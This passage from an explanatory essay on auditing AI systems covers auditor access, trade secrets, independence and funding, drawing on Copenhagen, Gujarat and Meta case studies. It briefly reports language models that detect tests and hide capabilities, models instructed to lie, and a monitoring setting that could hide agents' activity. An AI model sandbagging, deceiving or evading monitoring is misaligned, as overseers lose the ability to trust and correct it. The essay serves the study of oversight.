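The assessors suggested that dispatchers might distrust the alerts or tire of them, because fewer than one in five were correct. Requiring dispatchers to follow every alert might save lives if the software notices cardiac arrests that people miss. But it would also remove the dispatchers' discretion and send ambulances to many people who did not need them, possibly delaying help for others. The assessors did not settle whether such a requirement would be right.

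They made five preliminary recommendations:

1. Give dispatchers explanations of the software's predictions.
2. Train it on more representative data, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on it.
3. Involve patients and callers in its redesign.
4. Study how the dispatchers' questions affect its accuracy.
5. Ask the authorities whether it needs certification as a medical device.

The assessors published all this before the final step of the assess phase, in which they were to verify the claims about the system.

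Corti's chief technology officer, Lars Maaløe, replied in December 2021, five months after the paper appeared, in a comment below DataEthics.eu's summary of the assessment, *Paper: How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI Guidelines in Practice*. He wrote that the software had performed better in the live trial than on the old recordings, and that nobody had properly tested whether dispatchers would respond to it. The distinction between the model and its use is fair, but an alert cannot help the patient if it does not change what dispatchers do.

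Most of the reply corrects technical details. The assessors had confused a language model with the separate component that turns speech into text, and had cited a Corti paper about a different application as if it described the cardiac arrest system. Corti could have pointed out these mistakes before publication without having any say in the conclusions, so excluding it completely led to avoidable errors.

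Corti also objected to criticism of how its software handled English, since it had designed the system only for Danish. But people who speak little Danish also call the emergency number, and the assessors had heard in a workshop that the software missed more cardiac arrests in those calls. Corti's answer may shift responsibility to the emergency service, but it does not help the callers. In its reply, Corti did not address consent or the protection of callers' data.

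### Independent experts or a self-assessment?

Zicari and colleagues call their work both an assessment by an independent team and a "self-assessment" conducted jointly with the system's main owner. Vetter and colleagues likewise refer to "independent third-party assessments" and also say that all of them were self-assessments conducted with the owners.

Each description is partly right. The outside experts had no financial stake in the system and took no payment from its owners. But Blomberg and a colleague from the emergency service, Helle Collatz Christensen, are among the paper's 40 authors, all of whom, the paper states, contributed to the design and approved the final version, so the people under assessment helped to approve it. In the pymetrics case, the outside auditors also wrote their own report, which readers could compare with the joint paper.

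The team excluded Corti because it had an interest in a favourable result. Blomberg had an interest too, since he had commissioned the software and run its trials, though his was presumably more professional than commercial. Even with him on the team, the paper stated that the software had shown no clear benefit. This is only weak evidence of independence, because he and his colleagues had already published that result.

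"Joint assessment" would be a more accurate name. It would indicate that outsiders had questioned the owners closely, without implying that the outsiders alone had reached the conclusions. Vetter and colleagues compare their role to scientific peer review. The comparison fits the advice they give, but peer reviewers do not normally become co-authors of the paper they review.

### Can the auditors say that a product should not exist?

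Critics commonly object that cooperative audits test whether a product meets a standard but seldom consider whether anyone should use it at all. A developer is unlikely to invite auditors to recommend closing the project, and a standard written by the developer is probably based on the assumption that the product should exist. AstraZeneca's auditors examined how the company managed its AI projects, and pymetrics' auditors took no position on whether employers should use games like the company's to select people.

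Assessors using Z-Inspection can ask the larger question of whether AI is the most appropriate and ethical solution to a problem, and Vetter and colleagues consider that question central. In Copenhagen the assessors asked how much improvement would justify using the software and whether it was worth its cost. But they left the larger question unanswered. They did not compare the software with an alternative such as more training for dispatchers, and none of their five recommendations was to suspend it until someone had shown a benefit.

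Auditors can question a product's purpose more easily before anyone depends on it. When Z-Inspection experts helped design a tool for detecting skin cancer, their disagreement led the owners to reconsider its main goal. In the Korean diabetes project, the technical experts judged the tool not yet ready for clinical use, and the medical experts found that its designers had not specified which decisions it should support. Neither group rejected the project, but both could criticise its basis while changes were still easy to make.

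An assessment form can also include rejection as a possible answer. In the prototype form in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), assessors must judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and one available rating is that they do not. The objection therefore accurately describes how these audits usually turn out, but the method does not require that outcome. Auditors who want to be able to advise against a product should have the question of whether its benefits outweigh its harms written into the scope before they start. The developer can still refuse, and the auditors can then say publicly that the question was excluded.

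### Giving affected people a part

Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing in seven countries and found that audits tend to lack robust stakeholder involvement. Developers also tend to involve stakeholders too little. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32 per cent of respondents reported that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people.

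In Copenhagen, the software's designers consulted dispatchers about how the alert should look but did not involve callers or patients. They reasoned that the patients were clinically dead and that callers did not care how the software looked to the dispatcher. But patients who survived, and relatives of those who did not, could have said whether callers should know that software is listening, or how many false alarms they would accept for each additional cardiac arrest detected. Immigrants could have described what happens when they call for help in imperfect Danish.

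It is unclear how far the assessment included the people affected by the system. Zicari and colleagues list patient representatives among the team, but Vetter and colleagues write that future medical assessments would benefit from including them. Vetter and colleagues suggest a team of fifteen, including two system owners and one user representative. Nobody on it represents the people affected, although the paper recommends giving them a working group.

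*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) offers developers a guide to three degrees of participation. In consultation, people comment on a product much as they would in ordinary user research. In inclusion, they have some influence over the result. In collaboration, they help decide the product's purpose through a lasting partnership. The guide recommends that developers pay outside participants, and prompts them to consider whether participants can disagree, refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

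Auditors could use the same distinctions. If the chatbot's auditors only asked claimants to comment on a finished report, it would be too late for claimants to add a question about reaching a human adviser. They would have more influence if they helped set the audit's scope and could publish a dissent alongside the findings. This would take longer, and a few representatives cannot speak for all claimants, but even a small group may notice a problem that no expert on the team has experienced.

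### When the assessors disagree

Involving more people also brings more disagreement. The Copenhagen assessors wrote that finding ethical issues was easy and that the challenge "was to stop responding". They split into four groups so that no single view would dominate, then required everyone to fit their concerns into the same short form. They admit that this lost some ethical nuance.

Some contradictions remained. According to the list of ten problems, dispatchers "were not involved in the system design", but an earlier section describes the workshops where they helped design the alert.

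In a later assessment, more than 40 experts examined software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients and identified more than 50 issues. Different groups described similar problems in different words and assigned them to very different EU requirements. The team used a language-processing program to find similar descriptions, and people from each group then agreed on a final list. A shared framework gave the groups common terms, but they still had to interpret it.

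Vetter and colleagues recommend stating both views when good evidence supports each. They sort conflicts between values into three categories. A "true dilemma" would arise for any AI system that addressed the same problem, and the owners should explain openly which value they have favoured. A "dilemma in practice" comes from the features of the particular system, so better data or design may reduce it. A "false dilemma" already has a solution that satisfies both values.

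The label matters because it determines whether the owners should repair the system or only justify it. In Copenhagen, the assessors classed eight of nine conflicts as true dilemmas. One was between fairness and accuracy, because biased training data might make the software less reliable for minorities. By the assessors' own definitions, this looks more like a dilemma in practice, and their second recommendation was to improve the data.

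## What must auditors see, and how are trade secrets protected?

A promise of equal advice is about the chatbot's answers, so auditors can test it by asking the chatbot questions. If the ethical standard also covers how the company treated callers' recordings, or what managers knew before the launch, auditors also need access to records and people.

Developers have mostly offered auditors the same access whatever the standard. Casper, Kolt and colleagues wrote in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, in which auditors send inputs and see only the outputs. They argued that auditors also need access to the model's inner workings (white-box access) and to the code, data and documents around it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that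 most outside evaluations still go through an external interface, although two developers have let evaluators work in their offices.

### Questions to the finished product

Black-box access works well for checking whether a system treats people equally. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain by seeing more. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions, to have gaps of varying sizes between the average predictions for two groups. A separate neural network served as the auditor and estimated each gap using 4 to 100 of the classifier's responses.

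When the auditor was a reasonably large network, more responses reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. These were toy systems with five inputs each, but the same reasoning applies to the benefits chatbot. To compare the advice given to fluent and less fluent writers, the university team mainly needs permission to ask many questions.

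*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, in which auditors question the system and see only its answers, as the minimum for any audit. The developer doesn't have to reveal its code, and the auditors can reuse their tests when the developer rebuilds the system. But auditors cannot tell from the answers what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues add that a finite number of questions can prove that a fault exists but not that the system has none. A developer who knows the questions can also correct those answers and leave the fault in place.

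### Internal scores and model weights

A classifier calculates a numerical score before it outputs yes or no, and a language model calculates a probability for each word it might write next. Auditors can use these scores and probabilities to check whether the developer is giving them genuine answers.

In their second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who cheats by returning the classifier's response to a different, similar input that leads to the opposite decision. They measured the chance that the auditor would find a swapped response more suspicious than an honest one. An auditor who saw only the decisions scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, however many questions it asked. Seeing the classifier's internal score added 8 percentage points on average, and seeing the layers of calculation behind it brought the average to about 69 per cent, which is still poor.

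The same researchers also looked for lies by four large language models, which had instructions to deceive and gave wrong answers about statements they otherwise judged correctly. A detector without access to the models' inner layers scored 90 per cent after training on 3,000 transcripts. With access to one inner layer, it scored 92 per cent after only 100 transcripts and 98 per cent after 3,000. But on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average was only 67 per cent, even with access to every layer. If such a detector found no lies in the chatbot's advice about appeals, that would be weak evidence that the advice was honest, unless the auditors had trained the detector on similar lies.

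A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Access to them lets auditors examine the whole model and experiment on it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. Auditors who can only question the model have to look for flattery in its answers, but those with access to the weights, called white-box access, can also test whether its internal state differs when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. Finding no difference is stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model doesn't adjust to the user's politics. Auditors can also train the model further on a few harmful examples, which shows whether the developer has removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse.

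### Data, documents, staff and live systems

Training data can explain why a system is unfair. *AI auditing* describes a hypothetical insurer that advertises "the fairest rates possible" but charges more in certain parts of town. Test applications would reveal the higher prices. An auditor with inside access could trace them to old data from a time when those areas had more young drivers and more reported accidents, so the insurer would know what to fix.

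Documents can show what a developer knew and how it reached its decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. For example, if a developer claims that its monitoring reliably catches misbehaviour, its records may show that it tested the monitoring only against weak attacks.

Staff can tell auditors whether people follow the written rules. At AstraZeneca, auditors could not have learned from documents alone that staff in some parts of the company had never heard of the document setting out its principles. Interviews are also limited, because employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations out of the auditors' reach.

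Auditors can see whether a safeguard works in daily use by examining live systems. During a 2026 inspection at the AI company Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found that changing one setting could hide AI agents' activity from the company's monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

### What developers fear, and what the safeguards cost

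An auditor who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to its rivals without meaning to. The word probabilities a model returns can also reveal secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators could use them to work out the model's size and architecture.

The usual safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement, which can also stop auditors from defending or correcting the public account of their work. When critics said that the narrow scope of ORCAA's audit of HireVue made it misleading, such an agreement kept ORCAA from rebutting them, according to *AI auditing*. But refusing to sign can limit what auditors see. The Copenhagen assessors had no agreement with Corti and never saw how its model worked.

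Developers can also require auditors to use company-run machines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a strict version that disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the auditors do. This makes the auditors depend on the company's equipment, as the Northeastern team did when pymetrics' virtual machine ran short of memory. The developer can also use the log to see which fault the auditors are investigating. The parties could agree that the developer will open the log only if it suspects a leak, though it might then take longer to discover a real one.

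A cooling-off period can stop auditors from joining a competitor immediately after an audit. It makes auditors harder to recruit, but they may then pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own engineers, whom rivals regularly try to hire.

The chatbot's transcripts contain details of claimants' debts, illnesses and family troubles. To protect their privacy, the developer could remove names and show the auditors only a random sample, so that they read fewer people's details. But the auditors may then miss rare faults. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious fault, a random sample of 500 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes a sample of about 3,000.

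Some technical methods return an answer without releasing the data behind it. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, suggest secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. For example, the chatbot's developer could supply a quality rating for each conversation, and the welfare office could supply each claimant's first language. The auditors would learn only the average rating for each language. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove a statement about its model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the model.

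These methods answer only the questions auditors think to ask. Someone reading the helpline's transcripts might notice that advisers were rushing callers, but someone who receives only an average will not. The methods also do not by themselves prove that the developer supplied complete and genuine data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect that the tools will need to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale.

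Leaked details of a system's filters could help someone get around them, and stolen weights would let a thief run the model without any filters. With remote access, someone could also steal an auditor's password. Supervised visits reduce these risks because the material stays on the developer's premises. They have a precedent in American patent litigation, where experts read the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices and may not remove copies.

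Site visits take time, and the developer has to vet the auditors and provide escorts. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while an escort is listening. Auditors can accept escorts near sensitive machines but insist on private interviews.

**Compelled disclosure in court.** Documents a company shares with an auditor, and the auditor's report, may become evidence in a lawsuit. A federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A non-disclosure agreement generally does not override such an order. But it can require auditors to tell the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

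Developers may also want to limit the auditors' notes, have lawyers review them or deposit them with a third party. Auditors who keep too few notes may be unable to support their conclusions if the developer disputes them. Depositing the notes harms the audit less than destroying them because it preserves the evidence.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that voluntary audits can expose willing developers to legal risks that unwilling ones avoid. But they argue that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an audit that could never uncover wrongdoing would provide no assurance. This seems right. Safeguards should stop rivals from using stolen training methods, but justice may require letting a claimant use evidence that the company misled her.

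### Checking that the evidence is representative

A developer may show auditors an unusually good version of its product, even without intending to deceive them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a model can change so much in the weeks before release that evaluators' results no longer apply to it. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, with the same tools and settings.

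After release, auditors can repeat some of their questions from ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. They need many questions because a chatbot may answer the same one differently each time. With access to the live servers, they can also compare cryptographic fingerprints of the model files. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints show that the weights are the same, but the developer could still have changed the instructions or filters around them.

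Auditors should choose which records they examine. Pymetrics chose which notebooks to show its auditors, so they had to assume good faith. Even a random sample can mislead if records are missing from the list it is drawn from, so auditors also need evidence that the list is complete. They could ask the chatbot's support staff about the worst complaints they remember, then look for those complaints in the incident log. If several are missing, the log is too unreliable to draw conclusions from. Auditors can also ask how the company assembled a dataset and request a fuller one, as outside investigators did at OpenAI in 2026.

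Unannounced visits make it harder for the company to change what auditors will see. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could agree to a visit within a certain period without knowing the date. Nuclear and food inspectors already work this way. Auditors would have to be vetted and have their equipment ready in advance, and some staff might not be available. Surprise is most useful for checking things that people can change quickly, such as whether they review alerts. It helps less with five years of stored transcripts, which are much harder to rewrite before a visit.

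Some language models can detect when they are being tested and hide their capabilities, which can make the test unrepresentative. Transcripts of real use are therefore a valuable check on test results, and another reason to give auditors more than the ability to query the model.

### The right to ask for more

Auditors cannot list everything they will need before they understand the system. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the contract give auditors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Auditors should also get any further information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

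Suppose the chatbot's auditors discover the vague advice about appeals and ask for the helpline recordings. The developer refuses because callers never agreed to let outsiders listen. Because this reason is specific, the auditors can propose an alternative, such as transcripts without names or a small sample to read at the company's office. If the developer had said only that the recordings were "confidential", the auditors would not have known what to propose. The auditors can also record the refusal in their report, along with the conclusions they could not reach.

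Developers and auditors may disagree about what the auditors need, and negotiating over requests can delay an audit. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. They observe that requests can be more or less dangerous than they look. For example, a small subset of a model's weights probably reveals little, but certain calculations based on the weights might let someone reconstruct them. An adjudicator would therefore need technical knowledge as well as independence from both sides.

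Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors measuring a fairness gap can accept more queries from a developer who won't reveal the model's internals. But no number of extra queries can replace that access if the auditors suspect the developer is swapping answers.

The contract should also specify how long access lasts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that evaluators with so little time can often find only obvious faults, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

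### When is a trade-secret claim sound?

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. A trade secret claim is therefore sound if disclosure would let a competitor copy something useful, such as a training method, a carefully assembled dataset or the code that makes the product fast. A sound claim is a good reason to control how auditors see the material, but seldom a good reason to withhold it from them, since an auditor who is bound to secrecy and works on the company's own machine reveals very little to competitors.

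A trade secret claim is weakest when the company wants to hide what its product does to people. Competitors gain nothing useful from learning that a chatbot fails to tell users about appeals. *AI auditing* expresses doubt that any company would openly argue that a harmful effect of its system has competitive value worth protecting.

American courts have long allowed governments to limit trade secrecy. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court found no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. In *National Fertilizer Association v. Bradley* (1937), it upheld a law requiring producers to print a chemical analysis on every package of fertiliser. *AI auditing* draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski to argue that the same reasoning could cover AI systems, whose "formulas" also determine what they do.

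*AI auditing* concedes that courts and legislators will not adopt Kapczynski's view immediately, and in 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a proposed law on disclosing cigarette ingredients because the law set too low a standard of public interest. These cases also concern what a government may require, so they don't give a voluntary auditor a right of access. But they undermine the idea that a trade secret automatically outweighs the public's interest in knowing what a product is. A confidential audit also requires much less disclosure than the fertiliser law did, because the auditor can examine secret information without publishing it.

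The hardest cases arise when the trade secret itself causes the harm. If an insurer's pricing formula charges more in certain districts, auditors cannot judge whether the higher prices are justified without seeing how the formula works. The insurer can reasonably ask them to read it under supervision and take no copy. If the insurer refuses to show it even on those terms, the auditors can still report the higher prices, but they should not certify them as fair.

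## Can auditors stay independent of a developer who admits and pays them?

Auditors who have seen everything they need must still report it honestly, and their ties to the developer can make that harder. Suppose the university team finds that the benefits chatbot gives vague advice about appeals. The developer could withhold the last instalment of the fee, or pay in full and hire a less critical team next year. The auditors may have come to like the engineers after six weeks in the developer's office, or one of them may hope for a job there. The developer could also stop answering requests for records, which would hinder even unpaid auditors.

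Fees, the hope of repeat work, personal closeness and the developer's power to refuse access each put a separate pressure on auditors, and a remedy for one may not affect another. The best evidence on fees and repeat work comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to send its pollution board a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases.

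The board, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit results unreliable, despite this system's safeguards. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At such prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

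Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they put a randomly chosen half under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

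1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

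Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The researchers concluded that the auditors were making up data.

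Across all pollutants, the colleges found that 56 per cent of readings at factories under the old rules were within the limits, while the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. The new rules cut this gap of 29 percentage points by about four-fifths but did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

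About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Part of this difference comes from several very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping their extreme readings, which the researchers believed were genuine, reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board seldom closed a factory or cut off its electricity for a small violation.

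The trial tested the four changes as a package, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed at the start of that year.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have a conflict of interest, or at least poor incentives, wherever the audited party hires them, but warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI auditing differs from pollution auditing in ways that affect each part of the package.

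Repeat checks are better suited to an ethical audit's measurements than to its judgements. A second team can repeat a pollution reading and compare the two numbers. It could also resend a fifth of the university team's test questions to the chatbot and count the vague answers. Repeating an interview with a nervous manager would be harder, because the manager would be better prepared the second time. Whether it is acceptable to leave out advice about appeals has no correct answer to check against, so two honest teams could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its answer.

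Random assignment requires enough competent auditors. About 40 audit firms took part in the Gujarat trial, and each audit took only three days of visits. The audit of AstraZeneca took 14 weeks, and a new team would have had to spend much of that time learning how the company worked. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that auditors in complex fields could be assigned for longer than a year.

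The biggest difference is that Gujarat's factories had no legal right to refuse, while a developer that has volunteered for an audit can withdraw if it dislikes its assigned auditor.

AI auditors may need such controls even if a reputation for leniency would ruin them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more when there are only a few auditors, but they add that recent American experience suggests it does not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

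### Meta and "independence by permission"

Nobody in Gujarat had tested what happens when auditors take no money but still need the company's permission. A group of academics did something close to this when they worked with Meta to study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected the 2020 US election. The project was joint research rather than an audit, since nobody judged the platforms against an ethical standard, but the academics relied on Meta for access just as auditors rely on a developer.

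Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the 17 academics. The founders of Social Science One, an organisation that builds partnerships between academics and industry, had recommended the two to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The academics agreed with Meta in advance that they could publish whatever they found. None of them took money from the company, a decision Tucker called "crucial to our independence" in Kurt Wagner's *Facebook researchers study 2020 election* (2020).

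The project also had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat in on 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read emails and drafts. When the first four papers came out, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stated that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model.

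He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. But Meta paid for the research itself, and it could block a proposal on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let them invent and test new versions of the feed.

Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. These academics turned down Meta's money and refused to become employees, so they never had individual users' data on their own computers. They checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

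They also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that Meta could have provided some network data and that another team was already using it. Michael Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

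Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. This order made scientific sense because the experiments were quicker to analyse and could show cause and effect. But it also led to first headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Meta benefited without having to overrule the academics, who had agreed to the order.

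### The feed that changed during the study

One of the first papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent smaller in the usual feed than in the newest-first feed, which made Facebook's algorithm appear to protect against misinformation.

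But the usual feed changed during that time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper had not reported these changes. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after election day and stayed lower until March 2021.

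If the emergency changes had lowered the share of untrustworthy content by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, without them the usual feed would have had roughly 22 per cent less of it than the newest-first feed, instead of 41 per cent less. The drop covered only a little over half of the experiment, so the corrected figure would probably be between these two figures. On these numbers, the finding would be weaker but would not disappear. However, the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues could not be sure that the emergency changes had caused the whole drop.

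Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That was a fair general warning, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system had changed during the experiment. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. If so, the researchers could have told their readers more than they did. The editors of *Science* published an editorial to draw more attention to the problem, because another election was approaching and people were citing the paper.

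There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could alter its algorithm to look better, and the public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect. An audit contract can require the developer to log every change to the system during the audit and give the auditors the log, so that they can report which version each result applies to.

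Even the critics, Bagchi and colleagues, needed an agreement with Meta to get their data, although the company neither funded nor reviewed their work. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022.

### Remedies for the pressure of money

**Payment in advance** prevents a developer from withholding the fee after a bad result. The Northeastern team had received the whole pymetrics grant before it delivered its findings. But auditors who hope to be hired again may still have a reason to please the developer.

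A softer rule is to ban fees that depend on the result. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the AI Evaluator Forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. The forum's standard for its members' work, AEF-1, requires them to minimise conflicts of interest, and SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, lists how it does so. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it doesn't let developers control its work through money or management. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses in each public report whether it received funding. It also decides its own methods, controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and states in them if it had too little access.

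These are good rules for a single assessment, but they don't limit how often SecureBio may work for the same developer. An evaluator could follow all of them and still depend on one large client for most of its income.

**Unpaid work** removes the fee and much of the financial reason to want another contract, but auditors still need access, as the Meta project showed. It can also exclude people without other funding, as the pymetrics auditors had feared. The academics in the Meta project had universities that could pay for research assistants and a public relations firm, and Michael Wagner noted that researchers in many other countries could not afford these. If all audits were unpaid, wealthy universities and charitable donors would decide which systems were audited.

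**Pooled funds** weaken the financial tie between a developer and its auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they belong to, would help start. An auditor would then no longer need to please the company it was assessing. But it might still avoid questions that would upset the whole industry, such as whether a class of products should exist.

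Who controls the pool therefore matters more than who pays into it. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, so the trial is not evidence that a fund run by the audited companies would work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) also leaves the Forum's members plenty of choice, describing outside assessments as something for companies to use "where appropriate".

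Charitable donors can have interests of their own. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million from donors including the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. These employees may want more accountability, as Brundage says, but they may also own shares in their employers.

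### Who chooses the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work?

Having someone other than the developer assign the auditor is the most promising way to discourage auditors from being lenient in the hope of repeat contracts, and the Gujarat trial is the best evidence for it. The assigning body could let the developer object to an auditor for a specific reason, such as a consulting contract with a competitor, but not choose the replacement.

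Brundage and colleagues' 2026 plan for auditing leading AI companies is less strict. It proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Standard terms would help because a developer could not reward an auditor for accepting a narrower scope or weaker publication rights. But a developer that makes the final choice can still pick the auditor with the most lenient record from several offering the same terms.

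Rotating auditors limits how long an auditor can profit from one client and how close the two can become. Gujarat's old rules included a three-year limit, but its auditors still reported false figures. An auditor who has to leave one factory after three years still needs other factories to hire it, so rotation may only spread the incentive to please clients across more of them. Rotation would do more good if an outside party also assigned the auditors.

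The same is true of **oversight**. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit board that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The reform did not include compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the US financial regulator supported, and companies continued to hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also ask companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good the audits are.

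Such a body would need to redo some of the audit work as well as inspect the paperwork. Gujarat's auditors submitted their reports in the proper format, and only a second set of measurements exposed them. For the chatbot, the overseer could rerun a sample of the tests and read some of the interview notes. Michael Wagner played a related role in the Meta project. He could not repeat the analysis, but outsiders know about the order of the papers and the missing network data largely because he was watching.

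Brundage and colleagues' plan has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations could gain a lot of work if developers adopted the plan. This is a good reason for the overseer to have no auditing business of its own, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### How close should auditors get?

Auditors who keep too far from the developer can end up knowing too little, which makes them easy to mislead and prone to mistakes. The Copenhagen assessors excluded Corti and then got some of its technology wrong. The Meta case gives another reason to work closely with the developer. If staff answer only the exact question they are asked, an outsider has to understand the company well enough to ask the right one. Michael Wagner thought that the academics had learned a great deal from Meta's researchers about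 how the company stores and organises its data, and the two sides often had useful arguments about methods.

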